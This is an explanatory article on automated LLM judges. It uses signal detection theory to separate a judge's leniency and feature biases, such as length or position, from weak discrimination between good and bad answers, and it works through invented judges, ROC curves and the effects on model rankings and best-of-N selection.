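# Biased judges and weak judges: telling directional bias from poor discrimination in automated evaluation

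## What an automated judge does and how it can be wrong

An automated judge is a program that evaluates answers in place of a person. It takes a question and one or more answers and returns a verdict. It is usually a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind a chatbot, given instructions on what to look for. Developers use automated judges because human evaluation is slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures, which compare an answer's wording with a reference text, work badly on open questions with many acceptable answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", and was the first systematic study of it.

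*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) treats a judge as the model plus the prompt template, the grading rubric, the settings for generating text, the serving software and the parser, which extracts the verdict from the model's reply. Changing any of these creates a new judge, and the old test results may not apply to it. The parser matters because models don't always return a usable verdict. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models checked feedback on students' programs, and about 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or in a form that the software could not match to an item.

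### The three verdict formats

Suppose someone asks what causes the seasons. Answer A correctly gives the cause as the tilt of the Earth's axis, while answer B wrongly gives it as the Earth being closer to the sun in summer.

A pass-or-fail judge accepts or rejects one answer at a time, so it should pass A and fail B. A scoring judge also takes one answer at a time but returns a number, perhaps 92 for A and 20 for B. One scoring prompt, from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), instructs the judge to consider helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness and return a single integer from 0 to 100. A comparing judge receives both answers and picks the better one, here A, often with the option of declaring a tie. Variants include ranking a whole list or grading against a reference solution, but these three types cover most of what follows.

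The choice of format matters more than one might expect. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three judges rate the same 15,406 answers in several formats. Under pass or fail, two or more answers tied for the top score in 77–78% of prompts, and anyone wanting the single best answer had to draw lots. The 0–100 scale did better, though nowhere near as well as its 101 values suggest: the judges put most of their scores on multiples of five, and the scale was worth only about 7 to 12 equally used levels. So a judge may have finer information about quality than its format lets it return. (These results come from taking the model's single most likely verdict each time. Averaging over the probabilities of different verdicts would recover some of the lost detail.)

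Comparing answers in pairs avoids the problem of coarse scores, but it requires more judgments, and the order of the answers can affect the verdict. Ten answers make 45 pairs, or 90 judgments if the judge compares every pair in both orders.

Judges now rank models on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and public leaderboards. They act as release gates, so a response or a new model version goes out only if the judge passes it. They pick the best of several answers a model gives to one question ("best-of-N"). They also filter other models' training examples, and their verdicts can serve as the reward in training, so that a model learns to produce whatever the judge favors. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, point to hundreds of documented production systems that use judges.

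### Gold labels and the table of verdicts

Checking a judge requires answers whose quality is already known. The verdict the checker takes as correct is called the gold label. It can come from an expert, a mathematical proof, a test that a program passes or fails, or the way someone built the item.

Expert labeling takes a lot of time. Jain and colleagues estimate that labeling the feedback of five models on 366 faulty student programs took 200 person-hours. Labeling takes less work when the answers are built from known pieces. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) assembled 210 short science answers this way and paired each with a checklist of ten claims it might contain. When an answer lacked a claim, it often had a sentence that asserted something else on the same sub-topic instead. Zhu therefore knew the right verdict for every claim on each checklist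 without asking anyone, though answers assembled this way may not resemble the ones a judge meets in use.

Not every reference qualifies as gold. Gondara and colleagues compared their judges with scores from another model, GPT-4, so they describe the results as agreement with a reference and avoid the word "accuracy". On matters of taste, there may be no single right verdict.

With gold labels in hand, every pass-or-fail verdict falls into one of four cells. Here is an invented judge on 100 good and 100 bad answers:

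| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Bad answers | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The true-pass rate, H, is the share of good answers that the judge passes, here 90/100, or 0.90. The false-pass rate, F, is the share of bad answers that it passes, here 30/100, or 0.30. H and F stand for the older names "hit" and "false alarm". In medical testing, H is called "sensitivity" and 1 − F is called "specificity", and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses those terms for judges. Scores can be put in the same table once someone chooses a pass mark. When a judge compares two answers, the corresponding error is picking the worse one.

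Both rates are needed because a judge that passes everything has a perfect H of 1 but also the worst possible F of 1. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor substitute because it depends on the mix of good and bad answers. The invented judge is right in 160 of 200 verdicts, or 80%. But only about 7.5% of the labeled feedback in Jain and colleagues' study was invalid, so a judge that passed every item there would have been right about 92.5% of the time. Most of the real judges in that study passed more than 96% of the valid feedback, and they typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback, which puts F above 0.75.

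### Leniency, feature bias and weak discrimination

The idea that one error rate can have different causes comes from signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s. Green and Swets published the standard early book on it in 1966. Suppose a person in a hearing test often reports a tone when there is none. The person may hear poorly, or may say "yes" on slight evidence. Signal detection theory measures how well the person distinguishes tones from silence separately from how readily they say "yes".

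Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* explains the model with the example of a foggy street. You hear what might be footsteps and see what might be a figure. Together these give you some amount of evidence that a person is coming. There is usually more evidence when someone is there than when nobody is, but the two cases overlap. You say "yes" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. For an automated judge, the evidence is whatever it extracts about the quality of an answer, and the threshold is how much evidence it requires to pass the answer.

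**Leniency and strictness.** A lenient judge has its threshold too low for all answers alike, and a strict judge has it too high. Medical schools know the problem well. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* describes "hawks", who fail most candidates because their standards are very high, and "doves", who pass most of them. In one case from 1974, which *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* recounts, 46.3% of the candidates in a hawk's group passed, against 66.0% of the rest. (A low pass rate alone does not make someone a hawk, since the candidates may have been weaker. That is why gold labels matter.)

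Model judges can be too lenient or too harsh. Claude Haiku 4.5, the judge Zhu tested, accepted 10.4% of the claims that were absent and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the model judge scored answers about half a point lower than human experts did.

**Feature bias** occurs when something other than quality affects the verdict, making the judge more lenient toward some answers than others. The halo effect is an example from human grading. *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations* describes how an examiner impressed by a student's communication may also mark up the student's other skills.

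The names for this failure in model judges come largely from Zheng and colleagues. In 2023 they built MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and compared model verdicts with the votes of human experts. They described position bias (favoring an answer because of its place in the prompt), verbosity bias (favoring a longer answer even when it is no better) and self-enhancement bias (favoring the judge's own answers, now usually called "self-preference"). They had too little data to tell whether self-enhancement bias was real. The list has since grown, and *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests for twelve biases and finds that strong judges still have several.

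A judge has **weak discrimination** when good and bad answers give it similar evidence. Moving its threshold for passing an answer can then reduce false passes only by increasing false rejections, or the reverse. The usual measure of discrimination is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the average evidence for good answers and for bad ones, in standard deviations. Zheng and colleagues listed this failure separately from the biases, as a limited ability to grade mathematics and reasoning. In one of their examples, GPT-4 could solve an elementary problem when asked directly but misjudged answers to it after reading a wrong solution.

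Real judges often have more than one fault. Jain and colleagues describe their judges as having an "agreeableness bias". The judges were certainly lenient, but I doubt that leniency was their only fault.

If leniency were the only problem, a stricter judge should have rejected most of the invalid feedback and little of the valid. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strictest of the fourteen judges, rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback but passed only 83.8% of the valid, the lowest share. This compares different models, so it is suggestive at best, but it looks like weak discrimination with a stricter threshold.

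"Bias" and "sensitivity" mean different things in different fields. In signal detection theory, "bias" means where the threshold is set, which is how lenient or strict the judge is. In work on model judges, it usually means a feature bias, and sometimes, as with "agreeableness bias", any lopsided pattern of errors. "Sensitivity" means H in medicine and d′ in psychology. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) and *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) both use the psychological sense. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* also makes the same criticism of accuracy figures for AI agents, that one number mixes failing to recognize a situation with being too ready or too reluctant to act on it.

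### Errors that repeat and errors that do not

The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is good or bad. If a judge has a 30% chance of passing any bad answer, independently on each run, taking the majority verdict of five runs cuts the false-pass rate to about 16%. Repeatable error recurs whenever the judge grades the same answer, so rerunning the judge does not remove it.

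Automated judges make both random errors and biased ones. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, ran two OpenAI judges 50 times on each of 29 pairs of answers, and on average 13.6% of the runs went against the majority verdict for the pair. This figure probably overstates the random error, because the study deliberately used close matches and also shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so some of the minority verdicts may be due to position bias.

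Other evidence points to judges mostly repeating their errors. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) took repeated votes from single judges and measured how strongly the errors were correlated. For the Qwen3 models on one benchmark, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97. The standard formula for the equivalent number of independent votes is k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of votes and ρ is the correlation between them. Five votes with a correlation of 0.95 therefore carry about as much information as 1.04 independent votes.

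A consistent judge is not necessarily a good one. Of the judges that Norman and colleagues reran, Qwen 3 8B had the highest agreement with itself (0.992, where 1 is perfect), but it also had the largest position bias in their study.

However, rerunning a judge doesn't show whether its errors come from bias or weakness, because a judge that misreads the same proof in the same way every time may simply be unable to follow it. Finding a bias for or against a feature requires sorting the answers by that feature.

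An invented example shows why. A judge scores 100 good and 100 bad answers out of ten, and half of each group is long. It gives every answer of a kind the same score:

| | Good answers | Bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 6 | 4 |
| Long | 9 | 7 |

With a pass mark of 7, the judge passes every long answer and fails every short one. H and F are both 0.5, the same as expected from a coin flip. Lowering the mark to 5 passes all the good answers but also half of the bad ones, and raising it to 8 fails all the bad answers but also half of the good ones. No single mark separates good from bad across all the answers, but a mark of 5 does so perfectly among short answers and a mark of 8 does so among long ones. Someone who had not sorted the answers by length would replace this judge as incompetent, although correcting its scores for length would have been enough.

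A similar problem occurs in research on human perception. Vloeberghs, Urai and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion*, simulated observers who all had the same true ability to discriminate. A fixed bias toward one response does not change measured d′, but d′ came out too low when the decision threshold varied from trial to trial. The simulated thresholds drifted over time, whereas a judge's may shift with the length of the answer. In either case, assuming a single threshold makes discrimination look worse than it is.

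Usami and colleagues found two judges that made the same error at nearly the same rate for different reasons. They gave the judges pairs of differently worded answers that met the same number of requirements, so the right verdict was a tie. Llama-3.1-8B picked a winner every time, and Qwen2.5-14B did so 99.2% of the time. When the order of the answers was reversed, Llama chose the same slot both times in 58 of 60 pairs, which is almost entirely position bias. Qwen did that in 32 pairs, but in 27 others it chose the same answer in both orders, so something in the text was affecting its verdict. Reversing the order cannot identify that feature. Until someone guesses what it is and sorts the answers by it, its effect will be recorded as weak discrimination.

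## Why one false-pass rate fits very different judges

A judge that passes three in ten bad answers has a false-pass rate F of 0.30, whether it had plenty of evidence against those answers and passed them anyway or had very little to go on. The signal detection model shows what F leaves undetermined.

### Two bell curves and a threshold

The model treats the evidence of quality in an answer as a single number. This number varies among bad answers, since some are fluent and nearly right while others are nonsense, and the model assumes that it follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). The number for good answers also follows a normal distribution, with a higher average. The "equal-variance" version of the model assumes that the two curves are equally wide.

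The scale is arbitrary. Landy puts the center of the bad answers' curve at 0 and sets its standard deviation to 1, so the center of the good answers' curve falls at d′. If the judge's threshold is at t, F is the area under the bad answers' curve to the right of t, and H is the area under the good answers' curve to the right of t. If Φ(x) stands for the area to the left of x under a standard bell curve, then

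F = Φ(−t)

H = Φ(d′ − t)

The function z reverses Φ, so z(F) = −t and z(H) = d′ − t. Subtracting gives

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

A judge is neutral when t lies halfway between the two centers, at d′/2. There it fails the same share of good answers as it passes of bad ones. The lean, c, is the distance from that midpoint to the threshold:

c = t − d′/2 = −½(z(H) + z(F))

A lenient judge has its threshold to the left of the midpoint, so its c is negative. (Landy uses the letter c for what is t here. It's worth checking the definition before comparing values from different papers.)

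Now suppose all we know is that F = 0.30. Since z(0.30) is −0.524, the threshold lies 0.524 standard deviations above the center of the bad answers' curve. The good answers have not entered the calculation at all. In terms of discrimination and lean, we have

c + d′/2 = 0.524

which is one equation with two unknowns. A judge with d′ = 0 and c = 0.524 satisfies it by passing 30% of everything, good or bad. So does a judge with d′ = 4 and c = −1.48, which passes practically every good answer.

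### Judges A, B and C

Here are three invented judges that all satisfy the equation.

| | F | H | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.30 | 0.976 | 2.5 | −0.73 |
| Judge B | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 0 |
| Judge C, all answers | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.8 | −0.38 |
| Judge C, long answers | 0.45 | 0.97 | 2.0 | −0.87 |
| Judge C, short answers | 0.15 | 0.83 | 2.0 | 0.04 |

Judge A is sharp but lenient, while Judge B is weak but neutral. Suppose someone decides that 30% is too many false passes and raises both thresholds to t = 1.25, which lowers F to about 0.106. Judge A still passes Φ(2.5 − 1.25), or 89%, of the good answers, but Judge B passes only Φ(1.05 − 1.25), or 42%. The new threshold makes A neutral and B as strict as A used to be lenient.

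This assumes the threshold can move while d′ stays the same, which may not hold in practice. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, raising the temperature (the randomness in a model's choice of words) changed both.

Measuring H as well as F distinguishes A from B without changing anything, because two rates can be solved for two unknowns. Judge C is harder to identify. It separates good answers from bad ones equally well at any length, but it needs less evidence to pass a long answer, with a threshold of 0.13 for long answers and 1.04 for short ones. Half of the good answers and half of the bad answers in the test are long, so the rates average out to F = 0.30 and H = 0.90.

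Those pooled rates look ordinary. They match the invented judge whose 200 verdicts filled the earlier table, and WISE's *Signal Detection*, a statistics tutorial, uses the same pair in a practice exercise, with the answer d′ = 1.81. Two rates can't determine C's three unknowns, which are d′ and two thresholds. A checker with only these rates would describe C as a decent, slightly lenient judge. Computing the rates separately for long and short answers gives four numbers and makes the gap between the false-pass rates, 0.45 and 0.15, easy to see.

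C's overall false-pass rate depends on the mix of long and short answers, because it hides a gap between the rates for the two lengths. If 80% of the answers were long, the same judge would have a false-pass rate of 0.39. Raising both of C's thresholds by the same amount doesn't remove the gap. Raising them until F is 0.106 overall leaves C passing 71% of the good answers, about 18% of the bad long answers and only 3% of the bad short ones. With one threshold for both lengths, C could pass 77% of the good answers at the same F.

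### The ROC curve

Moving a judge's threshold from very strict to very lenient raises both F and H from 0 to 1, and plotting H against F gives the ROC curve. The curve for a judge that ignores quality is the diagonal, where H = F, and a better judge's curve bows toward the top left corner. In the bell-curve model, d′ determines the curve and the threshold determines the point on it. So A and B lie on the same vertical line, F = 0.30, but on different curves.

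If a judge returns scores or confidence ratings, you can draw its curve without altering the judge. Each possible pass mark gives one pair of F and H, as Landy explains for people who rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

The area under the curve, AUROC, measures discrimination without relying on a single threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen good answer yields more evidence than a randomly chosen bad one, so a judge that can't tell them apart scores 0.5. Landy proves that an unbiased observer shown one of each chooses correctly at the same rate. Under the bell-curve model, AUROC equals Φ(d′/√2), which is 0.96 for A and 0.77 for B.

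Judge C's length bias barely shows in its AUROC, which is 0.90 pooled and 0.92 within each length, a difference too small to prompt an investigation. The bias is much clearer when the pairs are sorted by length. If C compared answers on this evidence, it would pick a long good answer over a short bad one 98% of the time, but a short good answer over a long bad one only 78% of the time.

Real models with nearly the same hit rate can have very different AUROCs. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes a pilot study in which four commercial models judged whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI. None of them labeled more than 16% of the AI messages as AI under any prompt, so their hit rates looked about equally poor. But the AUROC based on their confidence ratings was between 0.69 and 0.90 for Claude Opus 4.6 and between 0.20 and 0.34 for GPT-5.4-mini. Claude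 Opus 4.6 would therefore have caught many more of the AI messages with a lower threshold for answering "AI".

GPT-5.4-mini's AUROC was below 0.5, which means it tended to rate the human messages as more AI-like than the AI ones. As Laubrock points out, a general tendency to answer "human" can't produce this, because it shifts the threshold for all the texts without changing their order.

### A precedent from radiology

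Economists have had to solve the same problem for human experts. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) studied radiologists looking for pneumonia on chest X-rays. Some diagnosed it far more often than others, even though chance largely determined which patients each one saw. The usual explanation would be different thresholds for diagnosis.

The radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more cases. If they had differed only in their thresholds, they would all lie on a single ROC curve, and those who diagnosed more often would miss fewer cases. They must therefore have differed in skill as well. Chan and colleagues estimated that variation in skill could explain 39% of the variation in diagnostic decisions. They also found that improving skill would do more good than imposing a uniform guideline on when to diagnose.

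Their model also shows that the less skilled radiologists chose lower thresholds, and they had a good reason to. Missing pneumonia is worse than a false alarm, and someone who reads X-rays poorly has to call more of them positive to avoid misses. In Landy's formula, the best lean, c, is log(β)/d′, where β depends on how common the condition is and how bad each error is. If half of the patients have pneumonia and a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, β is 1/4, and the best c is −0.55 for a radiologist with d′ = 2.5 and −1.32 for one with d′ = 1.05.

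Weak discrimination can therefore cause leniency, so finding that a judge is lenient is no reason to assume that it is otherwise sharp.

### A judge that sometimes guesses

F can also be split into two parts without the bell-curve model. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had language models mark the answers that nine other models gave to 400 trivia questions. The judges saw reference answers and had to reply "correct" or "incorrect". To measure leniency, Thakur and colleagues assumed that a judge applies the marking criteria properly with probability Pc and otherwise guesses, saying "correct" with probability P+ whether the answer is right or wrong.

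A good answer can pass in two ways, by proper marking or by a lucky guess. A bad answer can pass only by a guess. So

H = Pc + (1 − Pc)P+

F = (1 − Pc)P+

Subtracting F from H gives Pc, so Pc is Youden's J. Substituting J for Pc in the equation for F gives P+ = F/(1 − J).

For judge A, J is 0.976 − 0.30, or 0.68, and P+ is 0.30/0.324, or 0.93. On this account, A grades 68% of answers properly and passes nearly all of the rest. For judge B, J is 0.40 and P+ is 0.50, so B guesses on 60% of answers, passing half of them at random.

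Ten of the eleven judges that Thakur and colleagues tested look more like A, with a P+ above one half. Llama-2 70B, with a Pc of 0.66 and a P+ of 0.99, nearly matches A. The exception was JudgeLM-7B, with a P+ of only 0.19, but that figure is hard to believe. Combined with its Pc of 0.68, it implies that JudgeLM should have scored all nine models lower than the human markers did, yet the scores in the same paper show that it scored eight of them higher.

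The guessing model and the bell-curve model always give the same direction for a judge's bias, but they can differ on how well the judge discriminates. P+ is above one half exactly when H is greater than 1 − F, which is also exactly when c is negative.

### Why d′ and J can disagree

Suppose again that someone tightens judges A and B until F is 0.106. In the guessing model, this means guessing "correct" less often while Pc stays the same, so H falls by exactly as much as F does. The bell-curve model predicts something quite different:

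| H when F is cut to 0.106 | Bell curves (d′ fixed) | Guessing (J fixed) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Judge B | 0.42 | 0.51 |

On an ROC plot, J is the height of a judge's point above the diagonal. A fixed J gives a straight line parallel to the diagonal, while a fixed d′ gives a curve that starts and ends on the diagonal. Under the bell-curve model, making the judges stricter raises A's J from 0.68 to 0.79 and lowers B's from 0.40 to 0.31, even though neither judge's ability to tell good answers from bad ones has changed.

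Anyone who chooses a measure of discrimination therefore assumes a shape for the ROC curve, knowingly or not. Swets (1986) made this point in *Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy* about the accuracy measures then in use.

With Judge C, the wrong assumption could mislead an audit. Its d′ is 2 for both lengths, but its J is 0.52 for long answers and 0.68 for short ones. Someone relying on J would conclude that C has trouble telling good long answers from bad ones and might replace it with a stronger model, even though the only difference is that C applies a lower threshold to long answers.

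J can still be a good headline number in some cases. Using it only to describe a judge as it stands requires no assumption about bell curves. A judge also can't inflate its J by passing or failing everything, which is why *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) uses the equivalent difference, the rate of caught faults minus the rate of false alarms, as its main measure. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends J for choosing a judge that will compare models, because the measured gap between two models' pass rates is J times the true gap.

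But when a judge is chosen for its higher J, its lead may come partly from its threshold. In one of Collot and colleagues' examples, two judges look for safety violations in 1,000 responses, of which 83 contain one. The first judge catches 76% of the violations and wrongly flags 15% of the acceptable responses. The second catches 57% and wrongly flags 8%. J is 0.61 for the first judge and 0.49 for the second, but about half of that gap comes from the difference in their thresholds. Their d′ values are about 1.75 and 1.6, a difference too small to establish with 83 violations. J is the right measure for choosing between them if the thresholds are fixed, but if the thresholds can be adjusted, the two judges may be nearly interchangeable.

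The equal-variance assumption behind d′ can fail too. If the two bell curves are equally wide, plotting z(H) against z(F) gives a straight line with a slope of 1. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* found slopes of 0.52 to 0.84 for three models answering factual questions, where the evidence was the probability that a model assigned to its own answer. Slopes below 1 mean the evidence for correct answers was more spread out than the evidence for incorrect ones. With a slope of 0.6, tightening a judge's threshold to lower F from 0.30 to 0.106 would raise its measured d′ by about 0.29 with no real improvement in discrimination. Those models were not judging answers from other sources, so the exact slopes may not carry over. Still, when two judges have very different thresholds, a small difference in d′ is weak evidence that one discriminates better, unless there are enough points to show the shape of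 their curves.

### Accuracy and agreement mix the two failures

Many reports on judges instead give accuracy, or percent agreement, which is the same thing when the gold labels come from people. If a share g of the answers is good, accuracy is gH + (1 − g)(1 − F). Lean and discrimination both affect accuracy because they affect H and F. The table shows how accuracy changes with g, and adds the strict version of judge B, with F = 0.106 and H = 0.42.

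| Share of good answers | Judge A | Judge B | Judge B, made strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 70% | 85% |
| 50% | 84% | 70% | 66% |
| 90% | 95% | 70% | 47% |

The judges are the same in every row, but their ranking by accuracy changes with the share of good answers. When only a tenth of the answers are good, A and B are almost equally accurate, and the strict version of B is more accurate than both. When most answers are good, the ranking reverses, and A's leniency barely lowers its accuracy.

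Medical imaging researchers knew about this problem long before language models existed. In *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, Metz (1979) argued for measuring the whole ROC curve because accuracy has limitations, as does a single pair of sensitivity and specificity values.

Correcting for chance agreement helps only partly. Thakur and colleagues prefer Scott's pi, which subtracts the agreement two markers would reach by chance given how often they answer "correct". It separates their judges better than percent agreement does. For example, Llama-3 8B agreed with the human markers more than 80% of the time, but its Scott's pi was only 0.59. However, Scott's pi also depends on the mix of good and bad answers. For judge B, it is 0.40 when half of the answers are good and 0.13 when 90% are.

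Highly accurate judges can also be biased in opposite directions. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 60 combinations of model, prompt and settings, all between 92.7% and 98.3% accurate. On one subset of the answers, some judges made only false passes and others made only false rejections. More detailed prompts made the judges stricter without changing their accuracy much.

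For this reason *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a computer task, plots the share of successes each judge recognizes against the share of failures it recognizes. Most of the judges are lenient. Across all of them, wrongly accepted tasks outnumber wrongly rejected ones three to one, but this ratio, like accuracy, also depends on how many of the tasks failed.

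Balanced accuracy, the average of H and 1 − F, removes the effect of the mix. But it equals (J + 1)/2, so it depends on the threshold just as J does, and it doesn't show which way a judge leans. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* gives an example from a benchmark on when an AI agent should use a tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it most of the time, including many times when it shouldn't have, so Gemma needed a lower threshold and Phi a higher one.

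## Effects on ranking models and picking answers

Judges A, B and C all pass 30% of bad answers, but A separates good answers from bad ones well and is lenient, B separates them poorly and is neutral, and C passes long answers on less evidence than short ones. How much harm each judge does depends on what it is used for.

### Ranking two models

If a share θ of a model's answers is good, a judge passes Hθ of them correctly and F(1 − θ) of them wrongly. The expected pass rate is therefore

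Hθ + F(1 − θ) = F + Jθ

In a hypothetical comparison, model X's answers are always long and 60% of them are good, while model Y's are always short and 65% are good.

| | Model X | Model Y | Y's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share of good answers | 0.60 | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| Pass rate from judge A | 0.71 | 0.74 | +0.03 |
| Pass rate from judge B | 0.54 | 0.56 | +0.02 |
| Pass rate from judge C | 0.76 | 0.59 | −0.17 |

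With judges A and B, F is the same for both models, so it cancels out when you subtract one model's score from the other's. The measured gap is J times the true gap, so it is smaller, but the models stay in the same order. A's leniency makes both models look better than they are without favoring either.

Judge C has F = 0.45 and J = 0.52 on model X, but F = 0.15 and J = 0.68 on model Y. It therefore overstates X's score by 16 points and understates Y's by 6, which puts X well ahead even though Y is the better model.

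*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) gives the general condition for a reversal. The judged gap equals J times the true gap, plus a second term that arises because the judge's error rates differ between the models. The order flips when the second term is larger than the first and has the opposite sign, so it takes less bias to swap two models that are close. For C, using X's value of J, the first term is 2.6 points in Y's favor and the second is 19.6 points in X's favor.

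C can also reverse the order of pairs less extreme than X and Y. If all of Y's answers are short, C reverses the order once about 17% of X's answers are long, assuming that long and short answers are equally good.

C's length bias is large by current standards. Norman and colleagues audited 21 judges for verbosity bias on MT-Bench and measured less than 0.011 in every one. But they used only one prompt and one measure of length, and two models can differ in features other than length.

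### What more data can and cannot fix

A weak judge can still rank models if it sees enough answers. For an 80% chance of detecting Y's lead at the 5% significance level, the usual formula for comparing two pass rates q₁ and q₂ gives

n = 7.85 × [q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂)] / (q₁ − q₂)²

answers per model. A perfect judge needs about 1,470, judge A about 2,750 and judge B about 9,700. The gap is squared in the denominator, so shrinking it by a factor of J multiplies the required sample by roughly 1/J², which is 6.25 for B.

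C needs only about 115 answers per model for an 80% chance of a significant result, and that result will be that X is better. Collecting more answers narrows the margin of error, but the estimated gap between the models will still be wrong.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested real judges on a set that included statements with an added clause that sounded authoritative but had no content. Several judges, including GPT-4o-mini, favored such elaboration, although they penalized obvious filler. When these judges' comparisons determined which items ranked highest, the list converged to the wrong set, and extra comparisons didn't improve it. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that disagreement between judges similarly adds an error to benchmark results that extra test items can't reduce.

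The sample sizes above assume that each model answers different questions. Giving both models the same questions usually helps because differences in difficulty cancel, but a weak judge removes much of this benefit. Li shows that if the judge's errors don't depend on the model, N judged pairs have the statistical power of Nρ² pairs with known outcomes, where ρ is the correlation across tasks between the judged difference and the true one. The median ρ in Li's main dataset of coding tasks was 0.21, which would give 250 judged tasks the statistical power of about 11 tasks with known outcomes. The judges' errors in that dataset did depend on the model, so this is only a rough guide.

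The overall J may also overstate how well a judge can compare two models. Only tasks where one model succeeds and the other fails show which is better, and these can be harder to judge. On AgentRewardBench, a set of web-agent runs labeled by experts, Li found an average J of 0.55 on such tasks and 0.67 on the rest.

### Comparisons between real models

Li's coding tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, where an AI agent tries to fix a real software issue and the project's tests determine whether it succeeded. Three judges saw the agents' code changes but not the test results. Li compared each judge's verdicts with the test results for 20 pairs of agent versions, such as a model and its successor, making 60 comparisons.

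The judges were lenient, with median false-pass rates between 40% and 66%, and they ranked the 35 agents roughly correctly. But on the same tasks, they passed failed fixes from stronger agents more often than those from weaker agents. The false-pass rate was 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half.

This bias favors the better agent, so it tends to preserve the order and exaggerate the gap. On average, it added 6.8 points to the newer version's lead, while the judges' weak discrimination reduced the lead by about 4. In eight of the 60 comparisons, a judge's scores showed a significant improvement that the tests didn't confirm. For one update to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tests showed a change of −0.4 points, but two judges' scores showed significant gains of 8.0 and 9.6. No judge's scores showed a significant decline where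 the tests showed a significant improvement, or the reverse.

One judge did confidently reverse the order of two models on τ-bench, which simulates customer service and checks whether the agent leaves the database in the right state. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o's success rate was 9.0 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but the judge GPT-6 Sol put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead, with a 95% interval of 11.8 to 24.1. The other three judges got the order right but overstated the gap, reporting 11.3 to 21.1 points. Weak discrimination alone would have shrunk the gap, so overstating it is also a sign that a judge treats the models differently.

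GPT-6 Sol's written reasons point to a rule in the service policy as a cause. The rule forbids an agent to call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn, and Claude did this in every conversation. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in 31.7% of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations, and never when rejecting GPT-4o's. Since the prompt asked whether the agent had followed the policy, the judge was arguably right and the database check too narrow. Even so, someone using the judge to find out which agent completes more tasks would have chosen the wrong one.

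*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a different pattern of model-dependent errors. It found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one. It also found that judges underrate models more accurate than themselves, which is the opposite of what happened with the coding agents.

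The difference in a judge's J between two models can depend on the subject. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large check two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, Mistral Large's J was 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's answers and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's. In mathematics, it was 0.40 and 0.52, close enough that chance could explain the difference.

The same arithmetic applies when someone compares two prompts for one model. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, then sent varied follow-ups. An automatic scorer that combined rules with a language model flagged unsupported claims, and it agreed with the reference labels on 92% of 288 responses. On a separate set of 300 matched cases, the scorer's labels put the rate of unsupported claims 9.3 points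 higher after a follow-up expressing confidence in the model's knowledge than after a neutral one. The reference labels put the difference at 2.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Those labels came from another language model, so the study shows that the scorer distorted the comparison relative to that model's labels, but the true effect remains uncertain.

### Picking an answer that passes

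Judges also help choose one answer from many. In the simplest method, rejection sampling, a model answers the same question repeatedly until the judge accepts an answer.

Let p be the chance that any one sample is good. A sample is both good and accepted with probability Hp, and bad but accepted with probability F(1 − p). The chance that an accepted answer is good is therefore

Hp / (Hp + F(1 − p))

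This is a ceiling on success because drawing more samples makes it more likely that something passes, but doesn't make the accepted answer more likely to be good. With p = 0.2, the ceiling is 0.45 for judge A and 0.37 for judge B. Raising both judges' thresholds until F is about 0.106 lifts the ceilings to 0.68 for A and 0.50 for B.

A stricter judge also rejects more good answers, which matters when samples are limited. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that the chance of success with N samples is the ceiling times 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s = Hp + F(1 − p) is the chance that a sample passes. If no sample passes, the attempt counts as a failure. For the invented judges, this gives:

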